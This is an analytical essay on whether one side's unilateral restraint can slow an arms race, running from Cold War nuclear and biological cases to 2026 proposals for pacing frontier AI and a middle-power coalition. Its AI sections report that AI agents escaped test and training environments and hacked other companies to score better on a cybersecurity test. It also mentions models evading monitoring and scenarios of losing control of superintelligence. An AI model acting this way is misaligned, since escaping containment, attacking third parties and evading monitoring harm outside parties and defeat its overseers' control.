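A government can limit itself without waiting for its rival to sign anything. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, set out how this might slow an arms race in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He thought that the United States and the Soviet Union were arming largely out of fear of each other, and that talks kept failing because neither believed what the other said. Actions might be more convincing. His method goes roughly like this:

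1. A government announces a limited step in advance and explains that it wants to reduce tension.
2. It takes the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything, and in a way the rival can check.
3. It invites the rival to respond with a step of its own, which need not be identical.
4. If the rival responds, the government takes a somewhat larger step. If the rival exploits the restraint, the government reverses by about the same amount.

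Osgood wanted the first government to keep taking conciliatory steps for a while even if its rival did not respond, since a suspicious government would need time to decide that the offer was not a trick. But he thought no step should weaken the country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so that it would still be protected if it had misjudged its rival.

### When does it pay to follow?

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, and each scores the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). A cautious country likes mutual restraint best, while a racing country would rather be the only one racing.

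| Outcome | Cautious country's score | Racing country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races and the other holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the other races | 1 | 1 |

A cautious country does best by copying its rival, but it has to guess what the rival will do. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only when *p* is above one half, so two cautious countries could race for years if each thought the other had a 40% chance of holding back. If one of them visibly stops, the other no longer has to guess and does best by stopping too.

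A racing country scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, so a rival that holds back once gives it the outcome it likes best. Small repeated steps may still work, because the country might hold back today so that its rival will hold back tomorrow. If the rival would never hold back again after one betrayal, cheating gains one point now and loses one point in every later round. With these scores, cheating brings no net gain on average as long as each round has at least an even chance of leading to another.

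That calculation no longer holds if one country can win outright, because a country that expects to win has no later rounds to worry about. Trump's remark that "whoever wins with AI wins" describes such a contest.

### Nuclear testing, 1958 to 1963

On March 31, 1958, just after finishing a large series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and invited the United States and Britain to stop too. Both countries went ahead with their own tests. In August President Eisenhower offered a one-year halt from October 31, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. The Soviets resumed testing before that date and set off two more bombs in early November. All three countries then stopped for almost three years.

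The talks stalled over inspections. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country would resume testing, and it did so two days later. It carried out 59 tests that year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series that big takes months to prepare, so the Soviets must have been getting ready while the moratorium still held. The United States resumed testing within about two weeks of the first Soviet test, and in 1962 the two countries together set off 175 bombs, more than in any other year.

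President Kennedy tried again on June 10, 1963. He said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and that negotiators would soon meet in Moscow. The Soviets published the speech and stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts, and ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In July, the negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban in ten days, and it entered into force on October 10. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere.

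A test ban was easier to agree on in 1963 than in 1958. Both countries had just completed huge test series and had less to gain from another. Atmospheric tests are also hard to hide, because fallout drifts across borders. The ban restricted little, which helped the negotiators agree quickly. It avoided the old quarrel over inspections by leaving underground tests legal, and both countries continued those tests for decades.

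### The biological weapons case

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, without asking for anything in return. The Soviet Union had insisted on negotiating about chemical and biological weapons together, but it dropped that demand in 1971. The two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it entered into force in 1975.

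The Soviet government was secretly expanding its own program while restraint by example appeared to be working. In 1973 it created Biopreparat, a large organization, to do the work behind a civilian front. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

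The convention had no inspections, so neither side could see what the other was doing. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. Honest restraint by one country may therefore not change its rival's behavior if the rival can't verify it. Nixon's advisers had judged that biological weapons added little to the American nuclear arsenal, so the Soviet violation did the United States less military harm than it might have.

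### Later attempts

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, and asked the United States to join him. He extended the halt several times and in 1986 let scientists from a private American group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration kept testing, more than 20 times, and argued that it needed the tests to keep its weapons reliable. The Soviets resumed on February 26, 1987. Gorbachev made much the same offer in October 1991, when the Cold War was over, and Congress responded within a year by suspending American tests.

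The fastest exchange came that same fall. After a failed coup in Moscow, American officials worried that a collapsing Soviet Union might lose track of its smaller nuclear weapons. On September 27 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, about 2,000 weapons, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. Gorbachev matched most of this eight days later. These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives took thousands of weapons out of service without a treaty, but they included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

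In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. The following April the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests like this. By the end of 2023, 36 other countries had made the same promise, most of them American allies. China, India and Russia, the only other countries that had destroyed satellites this way, had not. China and Russia also voted against a UN resolution supporting the idea, which passed 155 to 9.

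### What separated success from failure?

| First step | Could the rival see it? | Cost of being cheated | Route to a treaty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Mostly | Moderate | Almost three years of stalled talks | Collapse |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Low | Ten days of talks | Treaty |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | No | Low | Under three years, no inspections | Treaty, then secret violation |
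| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 | Mostly | Moderate | No American interest | No match |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Partly | Low | None | Quick match, largely carried out |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Yes | Low | UN resolution only | Match by allies, not rivals |

Whether restraint lasted depended most on whether each side could see what the other was doing. Leaders dared to go first because they had little to lose if the other side cheated. Reaching a treaty quickly helped in 1963, when both governments turned a promise into law before either had a reason to change its mind. But the 1991 exchange worked reasonably well without a treaty.

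Making a promise that was easy to keep and easy to check was not enough on its own to bring rivals along. The United States gave up very little with its anti-satellite promise, and anyone with a radar could see whether it had kept it, yet its rivals did not follow. The other side followed when it already wanted roughly the same thing, as in 1963 and 1991. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the payoff table fairly well.

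### The 2026 letter from AI company staff

The recent calls for restraint in AI came from companies and their employees rather than governments. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training its models.

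A week later, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers.

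The signers argued that no company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. This is nearly the opposite of Osgood's view that one country could usefully start. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company but said it would be needed "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers did not ask for a pause, and the letter committed nobody to slow down in the meantime.

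A follow-up report from IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. That would at least make it quicker to get from a first step to an agreement.

### Anthropic's plan for waiting periods

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, proposed three steps:

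- AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

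Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Nvidia's chief executive, however, had objected to a slowdown two days earlier.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation. Its most novel part would require a company that trained a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so the wait is meant to stop each generation from building the next one faster than people can follow. Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself and delay the main training of its next model by at least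 six weeks.

Critics estimated how much delay this would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

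These two estimates are not independent, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. Still, 126 days is only about a third of the shortest delay Amodei hoped for. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was much harsher about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thought that slowing to 85 km/h would have been a closer comparison.

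A small offer is acceptable as a first step in Osgood's sense, provided that larger ones follow when others respond. Amodei thinks other companies would respond because they compete for recruits. When Anthropic adopts a safety practice that attracts recruits, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and those companies then take an interest. This might well work between laboratories that compete for the same engineers in San Francisco, but it gives a laboratory in Hangzhou or Beijing much less reason to follow.

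### OpenAI's capability limits

Also on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

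OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, when it learns from huge amounts of writing. A lower score, or "loss", means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores a few days before. He acknowledged that publishing them showed competitors where OpenAI stood but thought shared safety measures were more urgent, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

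Anthropic answered on December 4, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published its scores too in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was "responding in kind". So far this is the closest thing in the AI industry to Osgood's sequence, because one company took a visible step at some disadvantage to itself and a rival matched it within about two weeks. But the companies only exchanged information, and neither accepted a limit.

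Kaplan also criticized the measure, using figures reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on a combined capability measure and GPT-4o scores 127. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from feedback. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

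Companies could also get around the limit by making their loss look worse without weakening their models. And if a limit applied only to the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behavior. He would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A treaty that limited only the compute used in the first stage would have a similar gap, which is one reason to count further training as well, as the MIRI agreement does.

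### Which of these depend on China?

| Proposal | Who would act | Does it need China? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing ("Pacing the Frontier") | The US government and others | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic now, others later | No |
| Limits agreed among democracies | Companies and their governments | No |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The US government | Yes |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | No |
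| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Companies under American law | No |
| Limits on capability relative to people | Every frontier laboratory | Yes, if they are to hold worldwide |

Only the proposals that do not need China's participation could start immediately. None of them offers China a specific trade, such as the United States waiting longer if China also waits.

China would also struggle to see whether the companies were keeping their word, because a company waiting 14 days looks the same from outside as one that isn't. Evaluators inside Anthropic could confirm the wait to an American audience, but Chinese officials would have to trust an American organization's report.

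Amodei's September essay had another problem as an invitation: it also called for tighter chip controls. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Osgood's method depends on the rival seeing a step as restraint, but Amodei paired his proposed slowdown with a demand to weaken China.

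A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, suggests that some people in China also feel trapped in the race. Liu wrote that if he slacked off or held up training, other companies' models would still develop, as Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. A cautious player reasons this way when it expects everyone else to race. But Liu also said that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, so an American slowdown designed to preserve the American lead would probably not reassure him.

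An American government that wanted to copy Kennedy could make a more visible offer. It might stop new training above some threshold for 90 days and invite Chinese officials to check this at one large data center. It could ask China to open one of its own, and extend the halt only if China did so. The visits would be essential to checking the halt, because the chips could keep running existing models in the meantime.

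### What if the rival uses the time to catch up?

Anthropic itself has made a version of this objection. In its case for American leadership in 2028, it argued that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also thinks that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. He is more open to pacing, in which governments adjust the speed of development to what institutions can handle.

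Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that OpenAI said the pause had "a real competitive cost". Both of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed accidents and were not offers to a rival, so they are weak evidence of whether a competitor would have matched a deliberate pause.

One reply is that modest safety measures barely affect the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety legislation would add 1–2% to the cost of training. If American companies could otherwise train a model ten times bigger than China's best, they could still train one about 9.8 times bigger. This is a good answer to people who think safety tests would let China win, but it does not cover a wait, which takes time rather than money. If a 60-day wait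 delayed American companies by four months and Chinese companies kept their pace, it would use up roughly half to two-thirds of a lead of six to nine months.

Amodei argues instead that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He supports three bills to tighten chip controls. Tighter controls may protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they also make the slowdown less likely to persuade China to follow. A government probably has to choose between using restraint to bring China along and using it only to gain time while staying ahead.

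Lifland chooses the first option. He argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international deal is probably necessary. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a treaty such as the MIRI agreement. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

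This proposal is the closest to Osgood's because it begins with a real sacrifice and can be reversed. But its first step is much bigger than Osgood recommended. Kennedy gave up atmospheric tests while keeping his whole nuclear arsenal, whereas a pause in AI research would use up the lead that makes it safe to go first. How much the United States would lose depends on how soon it noticed that China was not following. With a lead of six to nine months, American officials would have only a few months to decide whether to resume research, and they do not know what most of China's chips are used for.

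## Could other countries start without them and draw them in?

If neither the United States nor China will hold back first, other countries could form a coalition without them and then press both to join. The middle-power agreement, from late 2025, is a plan for doing this. Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens wrote it at ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti founded and runs. Miotti (2026) has since argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

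### Would middle powers lose whoever wins?

ControlAI's companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, considers what happens if AI does most of the work of improving AI. The country with the best system would then also improve fastest, so its lead could only grow. Eventually it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome every other country. The authors expect the two superpowers to put heavy state support behind a race, which could end in three ways:

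- One power wins and can dominate everyone else.
- People lose control of a very powerful AI, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.
- The power that is behind realizes it is about to lose and attacks the leader's AI program, starting a major war.

A middle power has little chance of winning the race to superintelligence and cannot stop it alone. It could ally with one superpower, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager". The ally would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. If a government puts those chances at 60%, 80% and 80%, and treats them as independent, the chance of all three is only about 38%. Even if all three happened, the government would have no recourse if its ally later violated its sovereignty.

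The authors are less sure what would happen if AI stalled before it could automate its own research. They still expect middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automate much of their economies.

This reasoning relies heavily on the assumption that a lead in AI grows by itself. That has not happened so far. Chinese models are probably less than a year behind American ones, even though China has much less compute. This could change as AI does more of the research. But a government that expects the country that is behind to keep catching up has less reason to fear that either power will win, and less reason to quarrel with both.

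### What would members commit to?

Members of the middle-power agreement would first accept limits on themselves. The agreement relies on a separate set of rules for these limits, such as Articles IV to IX of the MIRI agreement, which cover training, chips and research. According to eva b's summary of the proposal on the forum LessWrong, its authors wanted to work out how a coalition that starts without wide participation could pressure others to adopt such rules.

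The agreement would take effect once its members had a fifth of the world's GDP and population. They would then control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. They would also set red lines for AI research and development, each with a penalty for crossing it. The penalties would grow as a country did more dangerous work outside the agreed rules. The examples in the table are illustrations, not terms of the agreement.

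| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Trade restrictions on all non-members | A Dutch company cannot sell equipment for making AI chips to an American one |
| Stronger export controls | Members also stop supplying spare parts and chemicals |
| Targeted sanctions | Members freeze the assets of an AI company and its executives |
| Broad embargoes | Members stop trading with the country in whole sectors |
| Full economic isolation | Members stop trading with the country altogether |
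| Claimed right of self-defense | Members use force against a data center |

A non-member that stayed within the red lines would face only the first step. But American and Chinese companies already train models far above the MIRI agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the coalition used that limit as a red line, both countries would breach it immediately. Negotiators would have to set a higher line or give the two countries time to comply.

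The last step has a weak legal basis. The paper argues that extremely dangerous AI research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It* makes a similar claim under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept a narrow right to strike first when an attack is about to happen, but few would count a training run as an attack. Members could agree not to object to each other's strikes, but the United States and China would not have to accept the coalition's definition of an attack, and the Charter overrides other treaties.

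Using force against two countries with large nuclear arsenals would also be extremely dangerous. Most middle powers could not carry out the threat, and many depend on the United States for their defense. Scher and colleagues also allow narrow military action as a last resort, but in their plan the two superpowers would enforce the rules.

### Why should members act in unison?

ControlAI wants every member to impose each penalty at the same time. Outsiders would then know in advance what would happen if they crossed a red line, and retaliation would fall on the whole coalition. If the Netherlands acted alone, the United States could punish only the Netherlands.

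Countries that act together share the blame, but one member could still suffer most of the damage, because the United States or China would choose where to retaliate. If American retaliation cost a group of 20 members $100 billion, an equal split would be $5 billion each. If the full amount fell on the Netherlands, it would be about 8% of the country's annual output. Members would probably need a common fund to compensate whichever country was singled out.

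Governments can impose penalties together quickly when they agree. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the G7 and the European Union immobilized roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves. But the United States helped lead that effort, and it would be one of the targets if other countries used penalties to draw it and China into a treaty.

### How would the two powers' incentives reverse?

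The authors expect the coalition to grow because members could trade with each other while outsiders lost more and more of their markets. At some point, each superpower could badly hurt the other by joining first. If the United States joined, for example, China would face an economic bloc of the original members and its main rival. Each government would then have a reason to join before the other, to avoid being isolated.

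A coalition could plausibly draw in the United States and China if both governments care mainly about their relative position. Joining early would let either country regain access to the coalition's markets while hurting its rival. But it would also have to stop racing to develop AI before its rival did, and a government that expected to reach superintelligence soon might prefer a few years of isolation. The paper accepts that even full economic isolation might fail at that stage. The plan therefore works best early, when fewer governments believe the danger is close enough to justify it.

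### Who has something the two powers need?

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the United States depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for chip-making equipment, materials and memory, and that they depend on American processors, models and cloud services. The timings below are rough estimates of how soon AI developers would notice if a country cut off supplies.

| Possible member | What it could withhold | When developers would notice | Main exposure |
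|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines, which print circuits on chips | Years, or sooner without servicing | American components, Chinese retaliation |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for those machines | Years | Exports to both powers, American troops |
| Japan | Chemicals, wafers and equipment | Months | American security guarantee |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips | Months | American security guarantee, factories in China |
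| Taiwan | Finished AI processors | Weeks to months | Chinese attack, American arms supplies |
| EU | Access to a market of about 450 million people | Months after a decision | American cloud services and defense |
| India | Access to a market of over 1.4 billion people | Slowly | Tariffs |

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply their mirrors and lasers. But chipmakers already own hundreds of these machines and could keep using them for a while. A memory embargo would matter sooner, because the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory. Micron, an American company, makes most of the rest and could expand production.

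Taiwan has by far the most leverage over new chips, but it is in the worst position to use it. It needs American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, so it can hardly cut off both countries at once.

Even a complete embargo would leave the United States with its existing chips. If it has 72% of a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, it has about 12 million, and American companies could keep training on those for years. An embargo could greatly slow the growth of AI compute, but the coalition would still have to persuade the United States to stop using the chips it has.

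The EU's leverage is different because it comes from customers. Brookings notes that access to the European market has already changed the behavior of large American technology companies. An import ban would reduce those companies' revenue but leave their data centers intact, so it might affect investors before it affects engineers. It would also deprive European businesses of tools they use every day.

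India's large market gives it some leverage over companies looking for growth, but India supplies little that AI developers cannot replace. It may be freer to act than most countries. Drezner, in *The Middle Power Dilemma?*, doubts that the superpowers will force everyone to choose sides, and quotes a more pessimistic analyst who still thinks India may keep more room to maneuver.

### Who could act without American permission?

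Any of these governments could legally block exports. American export rules cover some chip-making equipment made abroad with American technology, so the United States can forbid a Dutch or Japanese company to export it, but the rules do not force the company to sell. The Netherlands already requires ASML to get Dutch licenses to export advanced machines, and it could stop granting them.

The members would still depend on supplies from the United States. ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and if the United States withheld it, ASML could not finish new ones for anyone. A coalition that wanted fewer AI chips might accept that, but the same machines produce processors for phones and computers, so the damage would extend well beyond AI.

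Countries differ much more in their political freedom to act. The Netherlands and Japan both tightened controls on chip-making equipment in 2023, but they did so at the US government's urging and mainly against China. Neither has tried anything similar against the United States. South Korea and Taiwan could do the most immediate damage, but they would also take the greatest security risk. India has more political freedom than they do, although it has less to withhold.

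The EU is probably the best candidate to lead, because it has a large market and much of the lithography supply chain. A law in force since December 2023 also lets it retaliate against economic coercion if a weighted majority of its governments agrees. Formal EU sanctions need unanimity, though, so a single government could block the third step of the coalition's ladder. EU members also disagree about how closely to work with the United States. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, the American-led group for securing AI supply chains, which the EU joined in late June 2026.

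### Could Washington or Beijing pick off members?

The United States has often dealt with its partners one at a time. In June 2025, when Canada was about to collect a new tax on large technology companies, President Trump broke off trade talks, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Nagy argues in *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure* that Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada failed to resist tariff threats together because each could do better by making its own deal. Members of an AI coalition would face the same temptation, and the reward for leaving could be larger, since Washington could offer scarce chips and access to the best models.

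Large members are harder to intimidate. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google almost €3 billion despite Trump's threats of retaliation. But a fine on one company is much milder than an embargo on a whole country.

In a LessWrong discussion of the plan, a commenter raised the problem of bilateral pressure. Someone replying for the authors called this a good point that they had not had time to address in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. The respondent added that superficial motives would be easy to break, and that a government would be hard to tempt only if its leaders believed the best they could hope for from superintelligence was for an American-controlled system to dismantle their state.

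Penalties for leaving might keep a nervous member in, but they would also discourage governments from joining. The argument about motives is stronger, because a coalition whose members mainly wanted cheaper chips or more influence would break up as soon as the United States made them a generous offer.

The United States could also pressure countries through their membership in existing groups. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that would tell partners they could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The immediate target was China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether officials would send the letter.

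China retaliates too. In fall 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which threatened to halt production at European carmakers, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. China Focus' *The Alliance Tax* (2026) describes how such targeted retaliation and the costs of American technology controls encourage South Korea, Vietnam and Canada to hedge. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India similarly delay decisions, align selectively and mediate between rival systems. To join the middle-power agreement, countries like these would have to give up the flexibility they have worked to keep.

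### How exposed are members to American services?

American companies provide around 70% of Europe's cloud computing. Hospitals, banks and ministries depend on it, and moving to another supplier can take years. After the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2025, he lost access to his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. A government considering an embargo would have to consider that it could lose access to its own accounts.

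Relying on American AI models creates the same vulnerability. Brookings reports that the American order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 required the company to block foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The order showed that Washington can cut off foreign users at short notice, though it was not a response to a coalition.

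Building national models reduces this dependence only partly. For example, Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings recommends that middle powers stockpile chips, make software portable between clouds and keep open-weight models as a fallback. These are sensible preparations for a coalition that expects retaliation. But Brookings advises against using supply-chain positions to exert any pressure, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid.

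Security guarantees are harder to replace. The United States stations tens of thousands of troops in Japan, Germany and South Korea, and all three rely on American nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germany could look to France and Britain for some protection, but Japan and South Korea have no nuclear-armed ally in their region.

### Could pressure speed up the race?

Export controls have already pushed China toward self-sufficiency. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that American controls convinced Chinese officials not to depend on anyone in sectors important to national security. A middle-power embargo could have the same effect in both China and the United States. Both governments might spend heavily on domestic chip factories and hurry to build superintelligence before the penalties became severe.

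The American controls are an imperfect comparison, because they were meant to keep China behind and China could not end them by accepting an equal limit. ControlAI's coalition would lift its restrictions on any country that joined. Its demands would also apply to both the United States and China, so each would have one less reason to suspect a plot by the other.

The LessWrong commenter who raised the problem of bilateral pressure also questioned the timing, arguing that American or Chinese leaders would accept enormous economic costs for a chance at decisive advantage if they believed superintelligence was two to five years away. The reply conceded that this was reasonable and said it was why the agreement includes a right of self-defense. It added that it would be surprising if the coalition formed so quickly that it never had to impose any of the conditional penalties. In worse scenarios,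 it said, economic measures might slow the American and Chinese programs and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence, which had a good chance of working.

This answer makes the objection more serious. A power that expects economic penalties to end in military strikes has a reason to hide its data centers, defend them and finish quickly. Slowing the supply of chips could still cause a useful delay, especially before either government thought it was close to winning. Late in a race, the same measures could increase the risk of the war that the coalition was trying to prevent.

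Some middle powers might prefer nuclear weapons to a coalition. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that building weapons of mass destruction could be cheaper than building AI infrastructure, and that joining a coalition also means giving up some sovereignty. Nuclear weapons might deter an invasion but would not protect against a misaligned superintelligence, so they would mostly appeal to governments that fear foreign domination more than extinction.

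### Bargaining for access or guarantees

Most advice to middle powers is less confrontational and accepts that the race will continue. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests that they help the United States beat China in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier AI. They would build up the factories, robots and chip-making that a country with powerful AI would need. Those with nuclear weapons would keep them for leverage. In a second stage, they would try to make sure that an American superintelligence refused to crush them, for example by demanding to see the written rules for how powerful AI systems in the American government behave.

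Such a deal is easier to sell in Washington than an embargo, but it depends on the United States being able to build a superintelligence that reliably follows the rules. The treaty drafters think nobody knows how to do that. If they are right, a guarantee written into the system would provide little assurance.

Leicht, who earlier warned against halting AI from a weak position, also wants middle powers to bargain with what they supply. If bargaining fails, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* proposes an allied frontier model as a fallback, which would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) likewise proposes that mid-sized economies pool their resources to avoid having to choose between dependence and weakness.

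A shared frontier model might protect its owners from being cut off, but it would add another competitor to the race. If a treaty's success depends on the least restrained developer, the new project would make success less likely unless it accepted the treaty's limits.

Some governments have already bargained for access to AI. Chatham House cites the United Arab Emirates, which gave up hopes of technological independence in exchange for American AI and large investments in infrastructure. JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026) instead proposes that America's partners use Pax Silica to promote shared standards for military AI. That seems a realistic way to win small changes to the rules, but partners are unlikely to be able to organize limits on American companies through a group that Washington leads.

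### Britain's Manchester Compact

No government has publicly endorsed the middle-power agreement as of early December 2026. According to Amadori, more than 70 British politicians from several parties have asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to lead an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence. Burnham has chosen a broader and softer approach.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham first offered Britain as an honest broker in September (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention,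 incident reporting and independent safety checks.

The government's own experts had just warned Burnham about AI. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) published a transcript in which Burnham read from a letter by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

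| | Middle-power agreement | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | Middle powers | Britain, through the G20 |
| Role of the United States and China | Targets of pressure until they join | Participants in the talks |
| Main demand | Stop work toward superintelligence | Keep humans in control, report incidents, allow checks |
| Penalties | Export controls up to claimed self-defense | None announced |

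The Compact is far easier to join, since Xi already says AI must stay under human control and neither government would have to stop a training run. Both governments would find independent checks harder to accept, especially if foreign experts took part. But a government could accept all the principles Burnham has described and still race toward superintelligence.

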